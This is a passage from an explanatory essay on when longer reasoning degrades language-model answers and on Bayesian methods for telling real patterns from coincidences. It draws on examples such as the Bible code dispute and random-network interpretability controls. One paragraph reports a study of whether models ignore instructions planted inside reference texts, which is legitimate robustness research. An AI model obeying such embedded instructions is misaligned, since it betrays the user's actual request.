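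In another task, models predicted students' grades from study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more than any other habit. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse in the controlled setting, while Qwen3-32B got better. In the natural setting, most results were flat or noisy.

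Relying on an unrelated feature can make predictions worse than using no feature at all. Suppose grades are measured in standard deviations from the average. If a student's study hours are one standard deviation above average, the best linear guess is that the grade is 0.73 standard deviations above average. The typical error of such guesses is √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68, compared with 1 for guessing the average for everyone. If a model applies the same 0.73 to a feature that has no relation to grades, its typical error is √(1 + 0.73²) = 1.24.

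Still, a model that has seen no grades can rely only on general knowledge, and it is plausible that tired, stressed students get lower grades. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's error fell, and Opus 4 still relied mainly on study hours no matter how long it reasoned. In their reasoning texts, the models looked for the most similar students and used those students' grades to guide their predictions.

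### Is the length a cause or a symptom?

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers simply because models think longer about harder problems (*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, 2025), and they get more of those wrong. The ranking in the natural setting controls for difficulty, because every question contributes one answer to every rank.

A subtler possibility remains, that confusion makes the reasoning longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distractors confuse a model in half of its attempts. Those attempts are long and right 30% of the time, while the others are short and right 70% of the time. Among five attempts at a question, the shortest will almost always be an unconfused one and the longest a confused one. Accuracy will then fall from about 69% for the shortest attempts to 31% for the longest, even if the extra tokens do no harm. DeepSeek-R1's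 fall from 70% to 30% could have happened this way, and the absence of a similar fall in the controlled setting makes that more likely.

The controlled setting is better evidence about cause because the experimenters chose how much thinking to request. But a person told to "ultrathink" a question would suspect a trick, and a model that has learned from people may do the same. The decline in Claude Opus 4 could therefore come partly from the request for effort rather than from the extra tokens.

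In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven existing sets of tasks and found a similar decline. An irrelevant document lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 70.8, and a misleading text written to resemble the question lowered it to 48.0. When distractors were present, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. This makes it less likely that the decline is specific to questions about fruit, but where the models chose the length themselves, it remains unclear whether longer reasoning caused the drop in accuracy.

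Longer reasoning also does no harm in many tasks. Gema and colleagues saw no decline on ordinary school arithmetic or on GSM-IC, an older set of school problems with irrelevant sentences, and had to construct new tasks to find one.

### What decides whether more thinking helps

The best argument for longer reasoning is that a model can't test a rule for a number series without working out which numbers the rule produces, and that takes tokens. This fits the results on random series, for which o3 and o4-mini invented fewer rules than the models that answered directly. But every sentence a model writes about a cue also joins the context and makes further sentences about the cue more probable, so the model can end up arguing for an idea it raised only to examine.

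Both things happen when a model reconsiders an answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that reconsidering repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × b

In *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, five recent models reviewed their own answers twice without learning whether they were right. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second repaired 264 and introduced 305, lowering it to 42.3%. These figures imply about 2,500 answers in total. The first review had already repaired the easy errors, so the share of wrong answers repaired fell from about 28% to 19% in the second, while the share of right answers spoiled stayed near 30%.

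The formula explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Llama 3.3 got 76% of school problems wrong when it answered directly, so reasoning had many answers to correct. Opus 4 got nearly all the fruit questions right before it reasoned, so if reasoning made one right answer in ten wrong, accuracy would fall by about ten points. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also fits the formula, since accuracy began to fall after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. Many long answers are harmless, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is merely wordy from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

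Whether longer reasoning helps depends on the model's initial accuracy and on whether the input gives it something to check its ideas against. In a number series, the model can test a rule against the numbers, and in the grades task it could use the real grades in the worked examples. A question about an obscure fact offers no such check, and longer reasoning does little there. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy on such questions hardly changed.

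Worked examples don't always help models ignore irrelevant details. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant sentence. Llama 3 8B did no better on the next problem, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Perhaps the grades of similar students are easier to use, because a model can copy from the nearest match, whereas solved problems help only if it recognises that the new sentence is irrelevant in the same way. The models in the grades task were also newer and much stronger.

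The model's ability also seems to matter. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models can ignore instructions that appear inside a reference text. Without thinking, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66% of the tests and the largest only 38%. Thinking helped only models capable enough to filter their own reasoning. Training can improve this filtering. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model both for right answers and for identifying the helpful information in a noisy prompt. Its average score with misleading texts rose from 24.6 to 33.4, though rewarding right answers alone raised it to 31.5. With a prompt meant to make the model more robust, the score was only 25.0.

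### An experiment to separate checking from storytelling

The experimenter, and not the model, should decide how long the reasoning is, and the prompt should say nothing about effort. One design has three steps:

1. Write each question in two versions, one with a distractor and one with a neutral sentence that has the same length and contains the same numbers.
2. Let the model reason freely, but interrupt it after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and make it answer each time. If it finishes earlier, its final answer counts for the remaining points.
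3. At each point, subtract the accuracy with the distractor from the accuracy with the neutral sentence.

As the reasoning gets longer, the difference should shrink if the model mainly uses reasoning to check its answer, and grow if it mainly uses reasoning to construct an explanation based on the cue. The test should include easy and hard questions, with and without worked examples, to show whether starting accuracy and the means of checking matter as much as existing results suggest.

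To test whether the cue acts through the written reasoning, the experimenter could swap the reasoning the model wrote for the neutral and distractor versions of the question, then ask for the final answer. Suppose the model gives the distractor's wrong answer 40% of the time when both the question and the reasoning come from the distractor version, and 5% of the time when neither does. If distractor reasoning after a neutral question gives 35%, the cue acts mostly through the reasoning, and a reader has some chance of finding the bad step. If it gives only 10%, while neutral reasoning after a distractor question gives 35%, the cue acts on the answer directly, and even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the chain of thought.

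## How to tell a real pattern from a coincidence

A model can justify a false connection with a fluent chain of thought, so a reader has to check the connection itself. This is hard because a coincidence usually provides some evidence. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory a person favours, but not necessarily enough to make that alternative credible. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is above 1, but the prior odds are so low that the posterior odds stay low.

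*Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) compares two experiments. In one, a researcher injects pregnant rats with a chemical that may affect the sex of their young, and the first eight born are all male. In the other, a friend says she can influence coins with her mind, and the first eight flips are all heads. Each result has a probability of 1 in 256 by chance alone. If there is a real influence, and every probability of a male or a head is assumed equally likely, eight in a row has a probability of 1/9. The likelihood ratio in favor of a real influence is therefore 256/9, or about 28, in both experiments.

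The conclusions differ because the prior odds differ. If the odds that the chemical works start at 1 to 4 (an invented figure), they rise to about 7 to 1. If the odds that the friend has psychic powers start at 1 to 1,000,000, they rise only to about 1 to 35,000, so the eight heads are a coincidence. She would need about 25 heads in a row to make the odds even.

A low probability is not enough to make something a coincidence. In eight coin flips, HHTHTTTH is as improbable as eight heads, but nobody would remark on it, because no plausible cause would favour it. When a New York lottery drew 9-1-1 on 11 September 2002, the lottery started an internal investigation, even though that result was as likely as any other, at 1 in 1,000.

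Griffiths and Tenenbaum also found that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately. They suggest that people reach irrational conclusions because they overestimate how plausible a new cause is, much as models in the first explanation start out biased toward finding connections. But a person or a model can also get the likelihood ratio wrong, most often by overlooking how many different matches would have seemed equally striking.

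### Counting the possible matches

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller argued in 1989 that almost any outrageous event will happen somewhere if there are enough opportunities, which they called the law of truly large numbers. In their example, given in MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, if each of 250 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of a surprising experience every day, about 250 people will have one daily, or about 91,000 a year. Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, summarises another of their points, that people remember notable events and forget humdrum ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for hidden meanings a hundred times and saves the three best answers is making the same kind of selection.

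Matches between pairs are especially common because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of things. Thirty numbers form 435 pairs. If each number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99, the probability that no two are the same is

(99/99) × (98/99) × (97/99) × … × (70/99) ≈ 0.007

so there is a repeated number about 99% of the time. *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013), a report on one of his lectures, gives a rule of thumb for an even chance of a match, which is about 1.2 times the square root of the number of categories. With 99 categories, this gives about 12 numbers. If numbers that differ by one also count as a match, seven are almost enough.

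Themes multiply the opportunities in the same way. Suppose a model may explain a series by any of 2,000 themes, such as atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone codes, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting a random series. On average two will fit. The probability that at least one fits is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the user had named one theme in advance and it fitted, the likelihood ratio in favour of that theme would be 1,000, assuming that a true theme always fits. If the model could search all the themes, finding one that fits has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.86, or about 1.2. The match is equally exact in both cases, so judging it requires knowing how many other matches the model could have offered. The calculation treats the themes as independent, but real themes overlap, which lowers the 86% somewhat. In practice, the hardest part is estimating how many themes there are.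 A chain of thought may list a few failed attempts, but it won't list the themes the model would have accepted if the numbers had been different.

### The Bible code

The best-known dispute over such hidden freedom concerns the Hebrew text of Genesis. If one removes the spaces from a text and reads every tenth or fiftieth letter, some words will appear. The distance between the letters, called the skip, can be any size, and one can also read backwards. A text of 10,000 letters contains about 25 million sequences of five equally spaced letters. If all 26 letters of the English alphabet were equally common, each sequence would have a 1 in 26⁵ chance, or about 1 in 12 million, of spelling a given five-letter word, so one should expect to find the word about twice.

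Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg accepted that such words occur in any long text. In a 1994 paper, they claimed more specifically that the names of famous rabbis appear unusually close to their dates of birth or death, although the rabbis lived long after the text was written. To test this, they took 32 rabbis, randomly reassigned the dates among them a million times, and measured how close the names and dates were each time. The names and dates were closer in the true pairing than in almost all the random ones, and they put the chance of such a result at 1 in 60,000.

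In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues repeated the shuffling with 200 million pairings and got an even more impressive figure. They blamed the choice of names, not the arithmetic. A famous rabbi may have several names, nicknames and acronyms, each with several spellings, and the list included between 1 and 11 per rabbi out of a much larger number in the literature. If there were only two acceptable sets of names for each of 32 rabbis, there would be 2³², or over four billion, possible lists. Most of these lists would resemble one another, so they don't amount to billions of independent attempts, but they still give many chances to find one that gives a striking result.

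McKay and colleagues used a small part of the same freedom in choosing names to make another list. With this list, they found an equally impressive result in the Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* (Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, *The Torah Codes*). Nobody believes that Tolstoy or his translator encoded the dates of rabbis, so the choice of names alone can produce a result this strong.

This demonstration doesn't prove that Witztum and his colleagues tuned their list. McKay and colleagues tested for tuning separately by making many small changes to the original experiment. If its designers had made their arbitrary choices without regard to the result, the changes should have strengthened the result about as often as they weakened it, but the great majority weakened it. In *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg report the same for a related experiment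 with the names of nations. The test is fair only if the changes are as defensible as the original choices, because replacing correct names with incorrect ones would weaken a real code too.

The result also depended on very little of the data. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most changed the figure from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One name out of 102 strengthened the result by a factor of 10.

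Witztum and his colleagues had taken some of the usual precautions. After Diaconis asked for a test on new people, they collected a second sample, the 32 rabbis. They also multiplied their smallest probability by four, the standard Bonferroni correction, because they had measured closeness in four ways. But no such correction covers choices that the researchers don't count, and a new sample offers little protection if people still choose the names by hand. Someone who asks a model to find a message in a text has the same problem, because the model can choose the code, the spelling and the message after reading the text.

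### Comparing the length of the rule with the data

One can measure how much information it takes to state a rule, instead of counting rules. A rule that takes as much information to state as the data it explains is only a copy of the data in another form. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a number from 1 to 99 takes log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits, and five such numbers take about 33.

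Ishikawa and colleagues used 81 arithmetic series, with nine possible first numbers and nine possible steps, so choosing one takes log₂ 81 = 6.3 bits. Stating that the series is arithmetic would add 3 bits if there were eight equally likely families of rules, for a total of 9.3. The rule therefore saves almost 24 bits.

An event that takes b bits to specify has a probability of 2⁻ᵇ. By Bayes' theorem, a saving of 24 bits therefore makes the rule about 2²⁴, or 17 million, times as likely as random choice, if the two were equally plausible at first. Long rules do worse because the bits needed to state them use up the saving.

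The method also works for patterns with exceptions. In the series 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, each number is eight more than the one before, except that the last is one too small. Specifying the exception takes 2.3 bits to identify which of the five numbers is wrong and 1 bit to indicate whether it is too large or too small. This brings the description to about 13 bits, plus a little to mark that there is an exception, which is still far below 33 bits. o3's answer left out the exception, so it was shorter but did not reproduce the series.

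A fourth-degree polynomial does worse. It replaces the five numbers with five coefficients. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, the polynomial can be built from the first number and its successive differences, which are 2, 31, −55, 95 and −125. These cover a wider range than the original numbers, and stating them separately takes about 43 bits in total. A better code could bring this back to 33 bits, but no lower on average, because every possible series has its own polynomial. Ishikawa and colleagues chose five numbers because they thought a rule, such as a cubic polynomial, would be too easy to find for four or fewer, while six or more would make the randomness of a series more obvious.

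Gemini's rule for the same series lists the first two numbers, which takes 13.3 bits and leaves 19.9. The rest of the rule is (2n − 3)², plus 2 if n is odd and at least five. Its four small numbers (the multiplier, the number subtracted, the power and the number added) take 12.7 bits if each comes from 1 to 9. "Odd" takes 1 bit and the starting position 2.3. That leaves only about 4 bits to specify the form of the rule, enough to choose among 15 forms. There are far more than 15 forms this complicated, so the rule is longer than the data.

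The weakness of this method is that a rule's length depends on the language used to state it. "The atomic numbers of the noble gases" is a short description for a chemist, but someone who had never heard of elements would have to list the numbers. Anyone can give a series a short description by naming it afterwards, so the language has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. The method can also miss a real pattern if the chosen language has no short way to express it. The digits of pi, for example, look random unless the list of possible rules includes pi.

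### Predicting the next terms

The simplest safeguard is to hold back part of the data until the model has stated its rule. If the numbers are random, a rule that predicts one exact number will be right about once in 99 times. In the earlier example, two of the 2,000 themes fitted the random series on average. After checking one held-back number, an average of only about 2/99, or 0.02, would still fit, and after two, about 0.0002. This check removes most lucky fits, and nobody has to estimate how many themes the model could have tried.

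Even an empty rule may become testable this way. Gemini's rule for 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 is a repeating cycle of four steps (9, 9, 10, 8). The next step would be 9 again, so the sixth number should be 49.

Prediction can also show that a pattern is real when it looks like a coincidence. In 1695, Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths at intervals of about 76 years. He concluded that they were one comet and predicted that it would return around 1758, which it did in December of that year. Griffiths points out that three observations are too few for any statistical test to give a significant result. Newton's physics also made a returning comet plausible, so Halley's prior odds were not very low.

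A correct prediction favours a rule only over rivals that predicted something else. For example, "each number is larger than the last" is true of any increasing series, so its success doesn't show what else determines the numbers. A wrong prediction refutes an exact rule, but not one that allows occasional exceptions. If the model changes its rule after a wrong prediction, the new rule has to be tested on new data, because the model has already seen the number it failed to predict. Some inputs, such as the text of Genesis or the events around a lost promotion, have no next term to predict. The user may still be able to show the model half of the available facts and check its theory on the other half.

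### What a model's report is worth

Often the only evidence a user has is the model's own statement that there is a pattern. Its value depends on how often the model makes the same statement when there isn't one:

likelihood ratio = P(report | pattern) / P(report | no pattern)

When Ishikawa and colleagues asked models to find the regularity in random series, the models failed to call the series random 87.2% of the time, on average. If a model always reports a pattern in an ordered series, its report is 1/0.872 = 1.15 times as likely for an ordered series as for a random one. At even starting odds, that report raises the probability of a real pattern only from 50% to 53%. When the prompt allowed the answer "random", false reports fell to 24.2%, which raises the ratio to 4.1 and the probability to 80%.

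The assumption that a model always reports a real pattern held in tests on arithmetic series, which every model explained correctly every time. Models could miss harder patterns, which would lower the ratio.

The averages also conceal large differences between the models. With "random" allowed and the same supposition, the results are as follows.

| Model | Patterns reported in random series | Likelihood ratio of a report | Probability of a pattern, from even odds |
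|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7% | 14 | 93% |
| o3 | 13% | 7.7 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 14% | 7.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 5.9 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 1.4 | 59% |

To judge how far to trust a model's report of a pattern, a user can measure how often the model reports false patterns when asked the same question. This requires null inputs, which are built to contain no pattern. To check a pattern in a list of sales figures, for example, a user could have a program generate twenty random lists of the same length and range, then ask the model the same question about each. If the model reports a pattern in 15 of them, its report about the real figures is weak evidence of a pattern. If it reports none, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as 14%, so twenty null inputs give only a rough estimate.

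A reported pattern is much stronger evidence of a real one if the model's rule fits the numbers. The rules that models gave for arithmetic series always fitted. For random series, according to the judge, models gave 14 fitting rules per 100 series with the first prompt and about 2 with the second, which allowed the answer "random". A rule that fits therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.14, or about 7, with the first prompt, compared with 1.15 for a reported pattern whose rule hasn't been checked. With the second prompt, the ratio for a fitting rule is about 45. These ratios apply to rules as simple as those for an arithmetic series. A fitting rule as contrived as Gemini's cycle of four steps is weaker evidence, because a real pattern would rarely lead a model to such a rule.

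These probabilities assume even starting odds, which is too high in many settings. If only one series in twenty has a rule, a ratio of 4.1 raises the probability from 5% to 18%. Asking the same model again doesn't multiply the odds by another 4.1, because whatever misled it once is likely to mislead it again. Another company's model may make the same error because it learned from similar text.

### When the answer is "random"

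A model allowed to answer "random" may do so even when the pattern is real. On average, the models gave this answer for 75.8% of the random series and 19.6% of the series whose gaps grow steadily except for one error, so they were about four times as likely to give it when the series was random. But o4-mini, the most reliable model in the table, was only 1.6 times as likely, answering "random" for 93% of the random series and 59% of those with an error. Its caution makes its reports of patterns good evidence of a rule, but also makes its "random" answers poor evidence against one.

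Weak patterns are especially easy to dismiss in short inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 20 flips give 12 heads. The likelihood ratio for this coin against a fair one is (0.6/0.5)¹² × (0.4/0.5)⁸, or about 1.5. Almost any test would miss this real bias. With 120 heads in 200 flips, the ratio is about 56. After 20 flips, the correct conclusion is that there isn't enough data, but a prompt that offers only "a regularity" and "random" as options doesn't allow that answer.

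Important discoveries can also begin as weak evidence for an implausible idea. Griffiths argues that this must happen whenever the accepted theory is wrong, since the better theory will seem unlikely at first. In 1854, the physician John Snow found that the victims of a cholera outbreak in London clustered around one water pump. Most people thought bad air spread the disease, and Snow found little evidence of contamination in the water, but he was right to take the cluster seriously.

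Other clusters arise by chance. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in groups. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London, where 537 bombs had fallen, into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The counts fit the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a uniform rate. At an average of one bomb per square, random bombing would miss about 37% of the squares and hit about 8% of them three or more times, which can look like clustering. Snow's cluster and the Londoners' were both worth investigating, but distinguishing them required a comparison with chance or further evidence about the cause.

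### Swapping the cue and changing the question

All these tests require a stated pattern. To detect a silent influence, one has to change the input instead.

The basic test is to replace the suspected cue with another of the same kind, such as one site number with another, and change nothing else. Deleting a token is a poor substitute because the model may use it as an attention sink. Small effects take many runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the model outputs "owl" requires about 390 runs of each version at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, someone who tests 20 cues that have no effect has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it is necessary to count the tests as well as the opportunities for coincidence.

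The choice of replacement matters. Replacing "koala" with "wombat" might leave the answer "eucalyptus" unchanged because both words suggest Australia, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the cue had no influence. Replacing one number with another might change the answer because of the new number, and the experimenter could wrongly attribute the change to the removal of the original. Using several different replacements makes both mistakes less likely.

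Swapping a cue can show that it influences the model's answer, but not whether it should. In the owl example, whether the site numbers should affect the answer depends on how the surveyors assigned them, which no test of the model can reveal.

To find out whether the question itself produced the pattern, one can ask again without implying that a pattern exists, in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answer is not in its context. One can also ask the model to explain why the series is random. If its answer follows the suggestion in the question each time, neither answer is strong evidence. But a rule that disappears under a neutral question may still be correct, since the hint can also help a model find a real pattern. One should then test the rule itself, by its length or its predictions.

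### Shuffling the input

Shuffling tests whether a pattern depends on the arrangement of the input. A researcher can rearrange the items many times and ask the model the same question about each version. If the model finds an equally convincing rule in most of the shuffled versions, the original pattern probably did not depend on the order. To test a relation between two columns, such as identifiers and favourite foods, the researcher shuffles only one of them.

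The number of possible orders limits how strong the result can be. Five different numbers have 120 orders, so even if the original order comes out best, it had a 1 in 120 chance of doing so by accident. An orderly series such as 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 is also orderly backwards, so its original order can at best tie for first with its reverse.

Shuffling also assumes that every order would be equally likely if there were no real pattern. Ishikawa and colleagues' random increasing series break this assumption. After shuffling, 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 no longer increases, so the original will stand out from the shuffled versions even though its steps are random. The test would then have detected only the increase, which was already known. It would be fairer to compare the original with new increasing series made from random steps.

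The Bible code experiment had a less obvious version of this problem. The rabbis had different numbers of names and dates, so some ways of matching rabbis' names to dates produced more word pairs than others. The correct matching produced more word pairs than about 98% of the random matchings, and this count doesn't depend on the text of Genesis. McKay and colleagues compare this to a long jump on a windy day. The contest is fair in the sense that every athlete has the same chance of a helpful gust, but the wind may still decide the winner. They couldn't establish how much this contributed to the result. When they used a test proposed by Diaconis that reduced the problem, the result was hundreds of times weaker.

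### Interpretable features in random networks

The remaining test is to intervene inside the model. If a particular feature causes a false connection, weakening it should reduce the error, while weakening a random feature should not. When Mai and colleagues tried this, weakening random features also produced much of the effect. Even a successful intervention shows only that the features can change the answer, not that the researchers have labeled them correctly.

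Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a reason to be careful with such names. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the initial list of numbers that the original model had learned for each token, but the copies had otherwise learned nothing from text. They serve as null models, in which a method for finding learned concepts should find none.

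They then took 100 features from each autoencoder and scored how well another model could interpret them:

1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters looked at the texts on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of what the feature responds to.
2. The researchers marked tokens in other examples, some where the feature was active and some where it was not.
3. The Llama model used the explanation to judge which examples had the correct marks.

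The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had overlapping scores. So an autoencoder can produce features that seem to have clear meanings even when the network has learned no language.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but fed the model new random numbers at every token, so that the same word looked different each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that the scoring method doesn't simply give everything a high score. It also suggests that the apparent meanings come from real regularities that were already in the text. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "steals", and an explanation such as "theft" will predict its activity well.

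Another measure did separate the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "steals" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. In the random ones it stayed low. It is an imperfect measure of abstraction, since the control with random inputs had a high entropy too.

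Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have found learned concepts in trained models; the autoencoders may still have found them. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smaller Pythia models, and the paper cites earlier research in which the same kind of score worked well for single-layer models.

A null model would be easy to add to Mai and colleagues' study. One could randomise the weights of Llama 3 8B, train a new autoencoder on the random network, and measure whether the reminder still makes features for negative behaviour more active. If it does, that part of the result comes from the reminder's wording. But a random network can't choose between two groups of animals, so this comparison would test only the change in feature activity, not the link between the features and the model's choices.
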